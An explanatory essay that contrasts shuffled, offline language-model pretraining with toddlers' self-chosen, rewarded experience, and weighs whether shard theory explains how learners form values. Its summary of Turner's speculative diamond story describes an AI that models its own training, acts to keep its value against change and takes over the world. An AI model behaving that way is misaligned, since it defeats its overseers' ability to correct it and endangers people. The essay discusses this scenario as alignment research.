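# Shuffled training data, self-chosen experience and how learners form values

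## How people and language models get the data they learn from

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, when developers run a huge amount of existing text through the network and adjust it slightly after each batch of predictions. The text comes in random order, and the network's outputs don't affect what it receives next. People, by contrast, experience events in sequence, and much of what they experience depends on what they have just done, including the pleasure, pain or praise that follows their actions.

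The difference between shuffled training data and self-chosen experience matters for theories in which values grow out of rewarded experience. The main one here is shard theory, which holds that values are learned influences on decisions, each active in some contexts and built up by past reward. One question is how much of these theories applies to a language model, whose main training contains no rewarded experience. Another is whether on-policy reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces its own answers and reward strengthens the better ones, supplies what pretraining lacks.

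### One document's way through pretraining

The developers of Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, decided which web pages it would learn from, and how often each would appear, before training began. They have published nearly everything about how they made it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they selected data for the smaller version, which has 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They began with 252.6 billion documents from crawls of the web between 2013 and 2024. Filtering for length, language and repetition, followed by several rounds of removing duplicates, left 9.7 billion. Within each topic, they then dropped the lowest-quality 40 percent and repeated the best documents up to seven times.

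A program called a tokenizer cuts the page into tokens. Pages vary in length, but the network takes sequences of a fixed size, so developers pack the pages together. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes joining documents end to end, with a marker after each, and cutting the result into sequences of 16K tokens. The bicycle page may end up between a court ruling and a recipe. Beam's developers also block the network from using one document to predict the words of another.

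Language models are trained on documents in random order. The developers of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, shuffled the whole collection of about 3.9 trillion tokens before training, according to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). Shuffling keeps the words within each text in order and removes only the connection between one text and the next. In *YuriiFormer* (2026), a paper on model design, a single starting number for the random number generator determines the full sequence of batches, so the order is fixed before the first update.

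The page's turn comes as part of a batch, the group of sequences that the network processes before one change to its weights. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 a batch is 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 4,194,304 tokens. A page of a thousand tokens makes up about one part in 4,200 of that. At each position the network assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability: zero for a prediction that was certain and correct, 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the average loss on the batch, and moves the weight a little that way:

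new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and the learning rate scales each update to the weights. In practice, optimisers refine this rule, for instance by averaging over recent gradients. In Olmo 3, the learning rate climbs to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 updates and eventually falls to a tenth of that, so a page seen late in training tends to move the weights less than the same page would have near the peak.

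Training usually doesn't return to the page after this update. Pretraining is a single pass through 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 1.4 million updates, and the page repeats only if it was given extra copies because of its quality score. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the later stages at 150 billion tokens of further training on selected and long documents and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, so pretraining accounts for about 97 percent of the total.

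In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a small model five times, shuffling the data differently each time. After 100 updates, 99.8 percent of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000, most completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000, the models generally wrote coherent sentences. But they often got better at an individual prediction and later got worse at it, although the random order kept the mix of text the same throughout.

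Developers shuffle training data partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains for long on new material loses what it learned from the old. This can happen because gradient descent fits the network to the current batch. Wang, Wang and Kunda (2018), in *Ordering of Training Inputs for a Neural Network Learner*, produced a small-scale version with an image classifier and twelve kinds of object. When they showed the network all the pictures of one kind before starting on the next, error rose sharply at every switch because the network tended to assign the new objects to the previous category. It also ended up less accurate than a network trained on the same pictures in evenly mixed batches.

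People who train very large models also try to remove connections between one example and the next, which they treat as noise. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) suspected that long documents were spilling over into several consecutive batches, which shuffling the documents beforehand cannot prevent. They hypothesized that the network then has to "unlearn" a small imbalance at each step. To fix this, they kept thousands of documents open at once and drew each piece of text from a randomly chosen one. In a small internal test, this cut the gap between the worst-predicted part of a batch and the average by 46 percent. In the large run, the gap shrank by a factor of more than four, but the developers had switched to a new data mixture at the same point, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement.

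### An hour of a toddler's day

Young children get their data in an order similar to the one that worked worst for the image classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that infants encounter objects in coherent runs of one or a few categories at a time, often because they are playing with them.

*How Do You Learn to Walk?* found that children aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play. They walked in short bouts along irregular paths. One of the researchers told Popular Science that toddlers usually veer off on their way from one point to another, perhaps to pick lint from the carpet, and that they took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregiver was not playing with them.

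In *Infant exuberant object play at home*, Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) filmed 40 infants during two-hour home visits and went through the video frame by frame. They found 10,015 bouts of handling objects, half of them shorter than 9.8 seconds. The infants spent 60 percent of their time with objects, and as much time with boxes, pillows and remote controls as with toys, according to *Let Babies Play!* (2021), a press release from SRCD, which publishes the journal. The families were mostly White, well educated and from New York City, and the mothers were present throughout, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

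A young child's actions determine what the child can learn from next. A toddler who crosses the room to a cupboard sees it up close, hears its door and may get a warning from a parent, none of which would happen if the toddler stayed on the rug. Picking up a toy makes it the largest thing in the child's view and gives a parent something to talk about, as McQuillan, Smith and colleagues (2019) note in summarising earlier work. A few months later, the child can also influence what a parent says by asking what the toy is called.

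### Six properties

The bicycle page and the toddler differ in several ways, and an argument based on one difference may get no support from another. Six properties are therefore worth considering separately.

| Property | Meaning | Toddler at play | Model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Successive experiences follow from one another | Yes | Within a document, but not between documents |
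| Influence on what is observed next | The learner's act changes its next input | Yes | No |
| Choice of task | The learner picks what to attempt | Often, within limits that adults set | No |
| Reward for one's own acts | A good or bad outcome strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to it | Yes | No; the loss measures the fit to other people's text |
| Continuity without resets | Consequences carry over, and nothing returns the learner to a starting point | Yes | The weights carry over, but the context does not |
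| Who sets the reward | The source of the standard by which outcomes count as good or bad | The child's body and curiosity, and other people | No reward; developers choose the loss |

The timing of experience can matter even when the learner controls none of it. Franchak et al. (2026) cite earlier research finding that infants' vocabulary correlates more closely with how adult speech is clustered over the day than with how much of it there is. The talkative periods may also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that clustering itself helps, but a count of words heard would not show this pattern.

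A learner can influence the data it learns from without choosing the task. A pupil whose teacher has her play chess changes the position with every move, though she did not pick chess. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) put most weight on choice. They write that children decide what to attend to, what to learn and when to act or watch, whereas in AI human experts make these decisions, so learning is in effect "outsourced". They are arguing for a different architecture and so have a reason to draw the contrast sharply, but published pretraining recipes support their claim about that stage.

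During pretraining, a language model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next. If the model predicts "wheel" and the author wrote "chain", the next input contains "chain", just as it would have after a correct guess. The model is also given the right answer, while a toddler who falls over learns only that something went wrong. One could object to the entry on reward by calling each prediction an act and a low loss its reward, but that would be a reward for matching text that was finished long ago.

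Resets are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. Experience typically comes in episodes, which are stretches of interaction that run from a starting state to an end, such as one game or one attempt at a mathematics problem. After each episode, everything except the system's weights returns to the starting state. A child's surroundings don't reset this way, so a cup broken at breakfast is still broken at lunch. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward signal. Some come from outside with the task, while the system generates others internally, such as curiosity or a taste for novelty. Children have both kinds without anyone having had to write a formula for them.

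### Shuffled, offline and off-policy

Pretraining data are both shuffled and offline, but the two terms mean different things. Shuffled data come in random order. Offline data are data the learner in training did not influence, whatever their order. In *Variety Wins*, researchers recorded the paths of 90 infants playing in a laboratory room and used them to train simulated soccer-playing robots. The paths were offline data for the robots because the infants had chosen where to go. If a programmer fed a robot these paths from the first step to the last, the data would be offline without being shuffled. Conversely, a game-playing program can store its own games and learn from them in random order, in which case the data are shuffled even though the program produced every move.

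Text written by other models also counts as offline data. Sirovatka and colleagues report that a data company used other models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of training text for the Trinity models. Trinity had no part in producing those tokens, so they are offline for it, just as the bicycle page is for Olmo.

Reinforcement learning adds a related pair of terms. A policy is the rule by which a learner acts: for each situation it gives the probability of each possible action, and in a language model the action is the next token. Training is on-policy when the behaviour it uses comes from the current version of the learner, and off-policy when it comes from someone else or from an older version. A toddler who learns to walk by walking is close to the on-policy case. The formulas that Dupoux and colleagues give for learning from observation and learning from action show where the difference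 lies. With θ for the weights, and in simplified form:

learning from observation: find the θ that minimises the average loss over examples *x* drawn from a collection *D*

learning from action: find the θ that maximises the average total reward over actions *a* drawn from the policy π_θ

Each update to the parameters θ leaves the training data *D* unchanged but changes the policy π_θ, and therefore the experience the learner will have next.

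There are three current positions on the two questions. Some hold that pretraining lacks the process that theories of rewarded experience describe, so those theories cannot explain any values a model has when pretraining ends. Others think this difference matters little, because the content of the data and the training objective shape the finished model far more than the order of the data or who produced it. Still others hold that on-policy reinforcement learning restores the missing process, because the model acts and reward strengthens the computations that led to its actions.

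## Shard theory: values built by rewarded, self-chosen experience

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. Their essay *The shard theory of human values*, published on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued that the genome doesn't hard-code most of them. A later review, *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, quotes their description of values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics", or rules of thumb that apply in particular situations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gave an example in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Seeing a friend smile sets off a reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. The theory is contested, partly because human values are to some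 degree heritable.

### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, assumes that a newborn's cortex starts with random connections, so the baby's first actions are also random, apart from some reflexes. Eventually she gets something sweet into her mouth by chance, and the taste activates reward circuits that the genome has built. This experience already has two of the six properties listed earlier, because the reward follows the baby's own act and her body sets the reward.

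The next step, credit assignment, determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. Udell expects the inborn version to be crude. One rule he considers plausible would strengthen whatever the brain started doing in the last 30 seconds. This would strengthen the reach for the cup, but also a leg kick that happened at the same time. He expects the kick to fade because kicking doesn't reliably bring juice. Credit assignment of this kind depends on the order of events. If someone cut the baby's day into moments and shuffled them, the half minute before the juice would no longer contain the actions that led to it.

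The baby now has a narrow habit, which Turner writes as "IF juice in front of me, THEN drink" in *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022). The habit involves no planning and does nothing when there is no juice in front of her.

The baby's habit grows because it affects what happens to her next. When the juice is beside her and she happens to turn towards it and drink, the reward strengthens the turn as well as the drinking. Later, she starts further away and wanders around until she is near the juice, where the old habits take over. The reward then strengthens walking towards juice too. Turner says the juice shard "chains into itself" because it leads the baby into situations where reward strengthens it again. Eventually a planning process takes several shards into account, such as those for juice and for friends, and settles on one course of action.

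This loop also involves the other properties. A baby who crosses the room for juice has picked a task that nobody set her, and her steps change what she sees. The loop also benefits from continuity, because she is still near the juice after the first sip. Self-selection, where a learner's own choices decide which experiences it learns from, distinguishes a value that can keep growing from a reflex.

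The loop only works if the outcome depends on what the learner does. One commenter on Turner's post called this "policy-caused variance". If a child always carries a juice dispenser, or is in a desert with no juice, seeking juice brings her no more reward than not seeking it, so reward doesn't strengthen the habit of seeking it.

Turner uses the same loop to argue that prohibitions make weaker values than positive goals. A person can usually avoid killing anyone without doing anything in particular, so a rule against killing has few occasions to become more sophisticated. He therefore recommends training AI systems to protect people rather than merely not kill them. He says this rests on his current guesses and intuitions, and he gives no experimental evidence.

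### How learners steer their own values

If reward shapes values and people choose much of what rewards them, then people partly choose what they will value later. Turner defines value drift as a substantial change in which shards dominate everyday decisions, caused by reinforcement events. In these events, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In one of his examples, cocaine produces a very large reward, which strengthens the decision to take it. This creates a strong new shard that influences the person in an unusually wide range of situations.

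People can foresee such changes. Udell describes someone who turns down a prestigious law school because it might strengthen an egoistic streak he dislikes, even though the salary would help with his other goals. Similarly, Udell says most people avoid heroin because they know it would be intensely rewarding and expect their other values to suffer. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply pursue reward, but weaker evidence for shards in particular, since anyone with other goals has a reason to avoid addiction.

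Choices made for other reasons can also cause drift. In another of Turner's examples, an atheist called Alice dates a religious man, Rick, and starts going to church with him. She tells herself that church is interesting, but she also goes partly because Rick will like her more. Going to church then becomes rewarding in itself, and she converts. Turner suggests that the shards concerned with Rick's approval hide the real purpose of going to church from her other values. Some readers found this hard to reconcile with the theory, because all the shards are supposed to use the same model of the world. Turner has said he is unsure how the hiding would work.

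A single reward doesn't have to change a person's values. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, peligrietzer reports taking ketamine before studying mathematics, finding the experience rewarding, and still ending up disposed against repeating it. The experiment had also revealed implications of the habit that conflicted with peligrietzer's already strong values. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that existing values can limit the loop.

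Turner also considers a kidnapper who ties someone to a chair and stimulates their reward circuits to turn them into an addict. He argues that the victim could, in principle, vividly imagine rescuing a puppy, and the reward would then strengthen altruism, because credit assignment works on what the brain is representing at the time. He doubts that people could really do this. If he is right about the principle, though, a learner's own thoughts influence what it learns from a reward, even when somebody else chooses the experience.

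Udell acknowledges a gap in the theory here. As people get older, they seem to get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and with no new reward or punishment. Inborn reward circuits should have no access to this kind of wisdom, and Udell has only a tentative explanation for this improvement.

### Turner's diamond story

Turner has also written a detailed story about how an AI system could come to value diamonds in this way. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values.

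In the story, the AI first learns to predict a large amount of data of several kinds. This gives it concepts for understanding the world, which Turner hopes include that of a diamond. It then learns to imitate recordings of people acting in a simulation, some of whom move towards diamonds because they want them. All of these data are offline.

After that, the AI acts for itself. Developers train it with policy gradients, a method that makes actions more or less probable depending on the reward that follows. They reward it for going near diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, other shiny objects or chairs, so that it doesn't just learn to approach anything shiny. The tasks grow harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving mazes, and each ends near a diamond. There are no resets, and the AI carries information forward in a running memory. It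 also keeps learning to predict what it will observe.

Turner writes that at this stage "future data depends on current weights". Those weights depend on past updates, and therefore on past data. He expects these dependencies to produce a network that connects its behaviour across situations in pursuit of goals. Suppose the AI tries a new route through a maze and finds a diamond at the end. The reward strengthens computations from the whole run, including those at the entrance, where the AI may already have represented a diamond somewhere ahead. Chess and mazes require different skills, but there is a diamond every time the AI succeeds, so Turner expects training to strengthen the diamond shard more than any shard for a particular task.

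He expects the same dependence to lead the AI to model itself. For example, if it is about to open a door, it can better predict its next observation by taking its own decision into account. He adds that this would not have happened during the earlier prediction and imitation, because the AI's computations did not affect its future training data then. In the rest of the story, the AI comes to understand its own training, takes steps to keep valuing diamonds, and eventually takes over the world to make them.

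Turner invented the details and expected many to be wrong. He thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from a process like this one. His list of open questions includes whether the concept of a diamond would form and whether the shard would survive as the AI became smarter.

His explanation also combines two processes that can occur separately. The first is delayed reward, where a diamond at the end of the maze strengthens decisions made at the entrance. Connecting actions into a plan needs delayed reward, but it doesn't strictly need the AI to have produced the data. The AI could learn from recordings of another system's runs, as long as they included the rewards. The second process is on-policy training, where the AI learns from its own runs, which allows a small initial preference to build on itself.

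### Two activities and an urn

Researchers can use a simple model called the Pólya urn to study the effect of choice on its own. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) describes these urns as abstract versions of self-reinforcing processes that depend on their own history. Researchers have used urn models to study learning since Erev and Roth's work on games in 1998, according to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

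Imagine a toddler who enjoys climbing as much as stacking blocks. An urn contains one red ball for climbing and one blue ball for blocks. Each time she plays, she draws a ball at random and does that activity. She has fun, puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour as reinforcement.

Her first choice is as random as a coin flip. If she climbs, the urn then contains two red balls and one blue, so the probability that she climbs next time is 2/3. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives a formula for the probability of any particular sequence of choices. For *n* choices of which *k* are climbing, starting from one ball of each colour, it simplifies to:

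probability of the sequence = *k*! (*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!

Here *k*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The number of sequences with *k* climbs is *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!), and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(*n* + 1). So after 100 choices, every number of climbs from 0 to 100 has the same probability, 1/101. Of these 101 counts, 42 (0 to 20 and 80 to 100) mean the child chose one activity at least 80 times. About 42 percent of children would therefore develop a strong preference, even though both activities were equally enjoyable throughout.

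If a parent instead flips a fair coin each time to decide what the child does, the child has just as much fun and still adds a ball after every activity, but the balls no longer affect what she does next. The chance that she does one activity at least 80 times in 100 falls to about one in a billion.

Early accidents have large effects when the child chooses for herself. If a parent arranges for her first activity to be climbing and then leaves her to it, the child has a three in four chance of favouring climbing in the long run. A parent who steps in after 100 choices changes the probability of her next choice by only about one percentage point. This is called path dependence, because the result depends on the route taken, including chance events near the start.

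Although losing choice matters a great deal in this model, the order of a finished record makes no difference. Suppose the child writes down her 100 choices, and someone shuffles the list and uses it to fill a new urn, adding one ball per entry. The new urn ends up with the same contents as the old one. No one could tell the shuffled list from the original, because every ordering of the same choices is equally likely. For example, climbing twice and then stacking blocks has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. Stacking blocks first and then climbing twice has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Mathematicians call this exchangeability, and both *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) and *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) state it for urns with any starting numbers of balls.

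A preference can also pass to a learner who chose nothing. If a second child fills her urn from the first child's list, she ends up with the same preference. Psychologists call her a yoked learner because she receives exactly the experience another learner chose. But if someone fills a single urn from the lists of 1,000 children, climbing has about a 97 percent chance of making up between 48 and 52 percent of the balls, because the children's preferences largely cancel out. Pretraining text is like the combined list because many people with different preferences produced it. Unlike the urn, though, a language model can use context to infer what kind of person is writing, so it doesn't have to average them all.

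### What the urn leaves out

The urn model is unusual in that order doesn't matter. Pemantle writes that this property, called exchangeability, "appears to be a stroke of luck" and that methods based on it rarely apply elsewhere. Balls also stay in the urn permanently, whereas neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. So the urn model can't show whether order matters for a language model.

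The lasting preferences also depend on the rule for adding balls. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the other colour too. Pemantle notes that even if the child adds 1,000 balls of the colour she drew and only one of the other, the proportions eventually return to half and half, but this can take far longer than any lifetime. With nine balls of the drawn colour to one of the other, halving an imbalance takes about 32 times as many draws as have already happened. With 1,000 to one, it takes roughly 10¹⁵⁰ times as many.

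Some kinds of reinforcement learning produce stronger preferences than the urn does. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied a common method called GRPO, in which a language model produces a group of answers to the same question and a program checks which are correct. GRPO gives every correct answer in the group the same credit, so a type of solution that appears more often gets a larger total boost. They compare this to a Pólya urn. In a simplified setting, the expected growth per update in the gap between the log-probabilities of two correct answers is:

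*η* × *A* × *K* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *η* is the effective learning rate, *A* the credit for a correct answer, *K* the number of answers in the group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the current probabilities of the two answers. The more common answer's lead therefore grows, while an answer with a probability far below 1/*K* rarely appears and has little chance to recover. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, three correct answers started equally likely, and GRPO concentrated on one of them at random.

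Preferences in the urn can settle at any level because each new ball matters less than the one before. The first added ball increases the urn's contents by half, but after 100 draws another ball adds less than 1 percent. GRPO has no built-in slowdown of this kind. Its updates do stop if every answer in a group is correct, because it measures each reward against the group average. Turner and Einhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that many policy-gradient methods can keep updating on the same kind of reinforcement event without limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and not just to a lack of exploration.

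Developers can counteract this narrowing. Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give more credit to rarer correct answers. This made the models' solutions more varied and raised the share of problems they could solve within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on one mathematics test. So how much self-selection narrows a learner's behaviour depends on the learning rule as well as on who produces the data.

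The urn model also leaves out the learner's surroundings. In the model, choosing to climb makes a child more likely to climb next time, but it doesn't lead her to a taller climbing frame or to friends who climb. The model also has no contexts, delayed rewards or plans, so it omits most of what turns the baby's reflex into a value in Pope and Turner's account.

### Which steps remain in pretraining

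Shard theory includes sources of learning other than reward. Udell thinks that reward alone is too sparse to train a capable mind, and that the brain probably also learns by predicting what it will perceive. Pretraining resembles this predictive learning. He describes supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with known answers, as reinforcement learning in which the system's outputs don't affect what it observes later. He therefore thinks shard theory may also apply to language models trained on shuffled data, though he is less confident in its predictions about them. Turner and others later looked for shards in a maze-solving network trained with reinforcement learning. Pope has argued that the order of training data matters little.

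| Step in the theory | The baby and the juice | A language model in pretraining | What happens to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance act | She happens to get juice into her mouth | It predicts the next token, but the text continues as written | Lost |
| Reward | The taste activates inborn reward circuits | The loss measures how well it predicted someone else's text | Changes form |
| Credit assignment | Reward strengthens whatever her brain was doing shortly before | The gradient shows how to change each weight to improve the prediction | Changes form |
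| Context-bound influence | Seeing juice in front of her leads her to drink | Particular contexts activate particular learned computations | Survives, though it may not amount to a value |
| Steering into more of the same reward | Her habits bring her back to juice | Its outputs have no effect on which text comes next | Lost |
| Connecting actions into plans | Turning, walking and drinking become one plan | It can learn how other people's plans unfold within a document | Changes form |
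| Influencing one's own value drift | As she grows up, she can avoid experiences that would change her values | It cannot seek out or avoid any training text | Lost |

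## The case that pretraining leaves this process out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks that language models and people learn to behave in fundamentally different ways. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". If the writer of a training text put the letter "a" next, the update makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context, with no reward involved.

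People have no such shortcut. A child who hears a parent say "juice" can learn to predict the sound, but to say the word she has to send commands to her own mouth, and no simple rule converts the predicted sound into those commands. Byrnes writes that "humans imitate other humans because they want to", and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire starts, and less likely to if someone you despise does. A pretrained model has no such preference about whom to copy. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes goes further and calls true imitative learning impossible in humans and animals.

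Dupoux and colleagues describe a similar gap. They argue that imitation requires both learning from observation (System A) and learning from action (System B). To imitate an adult, whose body is shaped differently, a child has to work out which of her own movements would reproduce what she saw. Robot developers often avoid this problem by having a person steer the robot, so the recording already consists of the robot's own movements. Text has the same advantage for a language model, because the model could output anything a person wrote.

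Byrnes may overstate the human side of the contrast. Drivers under stress sometimes steer into the obstacle they are staring at, which looks more like acting out a prediction than doing what they want. People also learn much without reward. Dupoux and colleagues cite research showing that between 6 and 12 months, infants get better at telling apart the sounds of their native language and worse at telling apart those of other languages. But this is a change in perception, and it doesn't show that preferences can form the same way.

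Byrnes also thinks today's models get almost all their abilities from imitation. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The probability doubles about 164 times in total, and 156 of those doublings happen in pretraining. The remaining eight could still matter a lot for values, because it may take only a few to make one existing disposition dominate another. A commenter on the 2026 post objected that developers now use more and more reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb could stop being true if this continues.

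In the same discussion, Byrnes said that language models are good at imitating "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not at imitating how Joe changes over that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject. Shard theory is about this kind of change. If Byrnes is right, a model can learn what people with certain values write without learning how experience gave them those values.

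### No goal and no view of the consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, objected in 2025 that predicting text gives a model no goal and no ground truth. The next token does give the model a target and a right answer, but that answer is only what the writer said next. It doesn't show whether that was a good thing to say, or what would have happened if the model had said something else.

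Dupoux and colleagues say System A struggles to tell causes from correlations because it only observes. They don't think learning from action is enough either. It often takes a huge number of attempts and needs a well-specified reward, which is rarely available outside games and laboratories.

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar focus on feedback in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023). Active inference is a theory of the brain in which a system reduces the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses, either by changing its predictions or by acting so that the world fits them. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that language models already come close to this. The models learn to predict text, and their outputs also change what text exists, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and pick up their phrases. The main difference is that "GPT isn't yet able to perceive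 the impacts of its actions", since developers train models only from time to time and on old data.

This could change if developers trained models continuously or gave them live access to the internet. It is also changing slowly as new models train on text that older ones wrote. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. If the next model comes up with the same explanation, it will predict those pages well, so training will strengthen the computations that produced the explanation. Kulveit and Hadshar call their expectations about such feedback speculative, and say it wouldn't mean that the model wants anything. In active inference, wants come from "fixed priors", which are beliefs that a person acts to make true instead of revising.

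### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

A system that learns from people's actions can go wrong when it starts to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model then trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

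First, the model has to choose a box. The expert opened each one half the time, so the model picks at random and gets, say, box 1. Next, it predicts what is inside. Whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there, so the model is certain of finding the prize. The true probability is 1/2:

after the expert opens box 1: P(prize) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

after the model opens box 1: P(prize) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

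In each line, the first product is for the case where the prize is in box 1 and the second for the case where it is in box 2. The model makes the mistake because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, even though only the expert's choice reveals it. Training a larger model on more of the same records wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

Seeing the results of its choices doesn't always correct the model. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is better than any given alternative by six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three, so even a losing play doubles them.

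In one of three sample runs, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. When Ortega and colleagues had the model learn only from the payouts and ignore its own choices as evidence, it moved towards machine 1 in all three runs. The first imitator behaved much like the child with the urn, whose early accidents grew into a preference. But the imitator's preference grew without help from reward, and only within a single run, since its weights didn't change.

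*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks a language model about a research paper and the model guesses that the author is called Maxwell. The name is now part of the text the model is continuing. People who write down an author's name usually know it, so the model may go on as if the name were correct. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes clear what the writer knew.

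Douglas and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings for the other five varied, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to expect success after flipping the last switches, even though it was guessing. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. Their measure of the gap between its expectations and reality fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so it had mainly learned how often it failed.

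The marked failures were essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data as ordinary text, retraining will only confirm its mistakes. The feedback that Kulveit and Hadshar describe could therefore make a model's errors worse unless the new data also include the results of its outputs.

### How an imitator's mistakes add up

An imitator can also get into situations that the expert never faced. For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a skilled driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. If the program drifts towards the edge, it has no examples of how to get back, so one mistake can lead to many more.

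Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two limits on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the learner's error rate, and suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1:

trained only on the expert's situations: extra cost ≤ *T*² × *ε*

trained on its own situations: extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × *ε*

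The error rate is measured in the expert's situations in the first line and in the learner's own in the second. The factor *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With an error rate of 1 percent, 50 steps and *u* = 1, the first limit is 25 and the second is 0.5. The first limit is a worst case. The formula for a sequence prediction example that Ross and colleagues cite gives about 9.4 mistakes for the same error rate and number of steps.

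Their method, called DAgger, puts the learner in the second case. The learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on these corrections along with the earlier data. This requires an expert throughout training, and it only helps much if the learner can recover from mistakes. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

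Foster, Block and Misra (2024) made the contrast less clear in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* by proving that learning from recordings can also keep the growth linear. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same rule at every step, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, as pretraining does. But people can continue the same text in many ways, and when experts vary like this, the growth can be quadratic again unless mistakes are recoverable.

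A language model also can't represent everything about how people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that next-token training can then produce a model that gets worse as its outputs get longer, even if the network could have represented a much better one. Every training method that adds up losses for individual tokens has a version of this problem, including methods that correct the model on text it has generated itself.

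*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' mistakes lead to more mistakes. The researchers asked models to keep a running total, looking up a number and adding it at each turn. Models were more likely to get later answers wrong when the researchers put wrong answers into their earlier turns, and using a larger model didn't fix this. Models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected. But developers also trained these models differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether training them on their own outputs made the difference.

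### Separating reward from influence

Pretraining lacks both reward and influence, but other kinds of learning lack only one of the two.

| | The learner influences its later data | The learner has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward strengthens behaviour** | A baby learning to like juice; on-policy reinforcement learning | Learning from recordings of another system's actions and rewards |
| **No reward** | DAgger; the padlock model training on its own attempts | Pretraining |

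Byrnes's argument is mainly about reward, while Kulveit and Hadshar's argument and the formal results are about influence. DAgger can prevent compounding mistakes without using rewards, and the padlock model learned how often it failed just by predicting the results of its own attempts.

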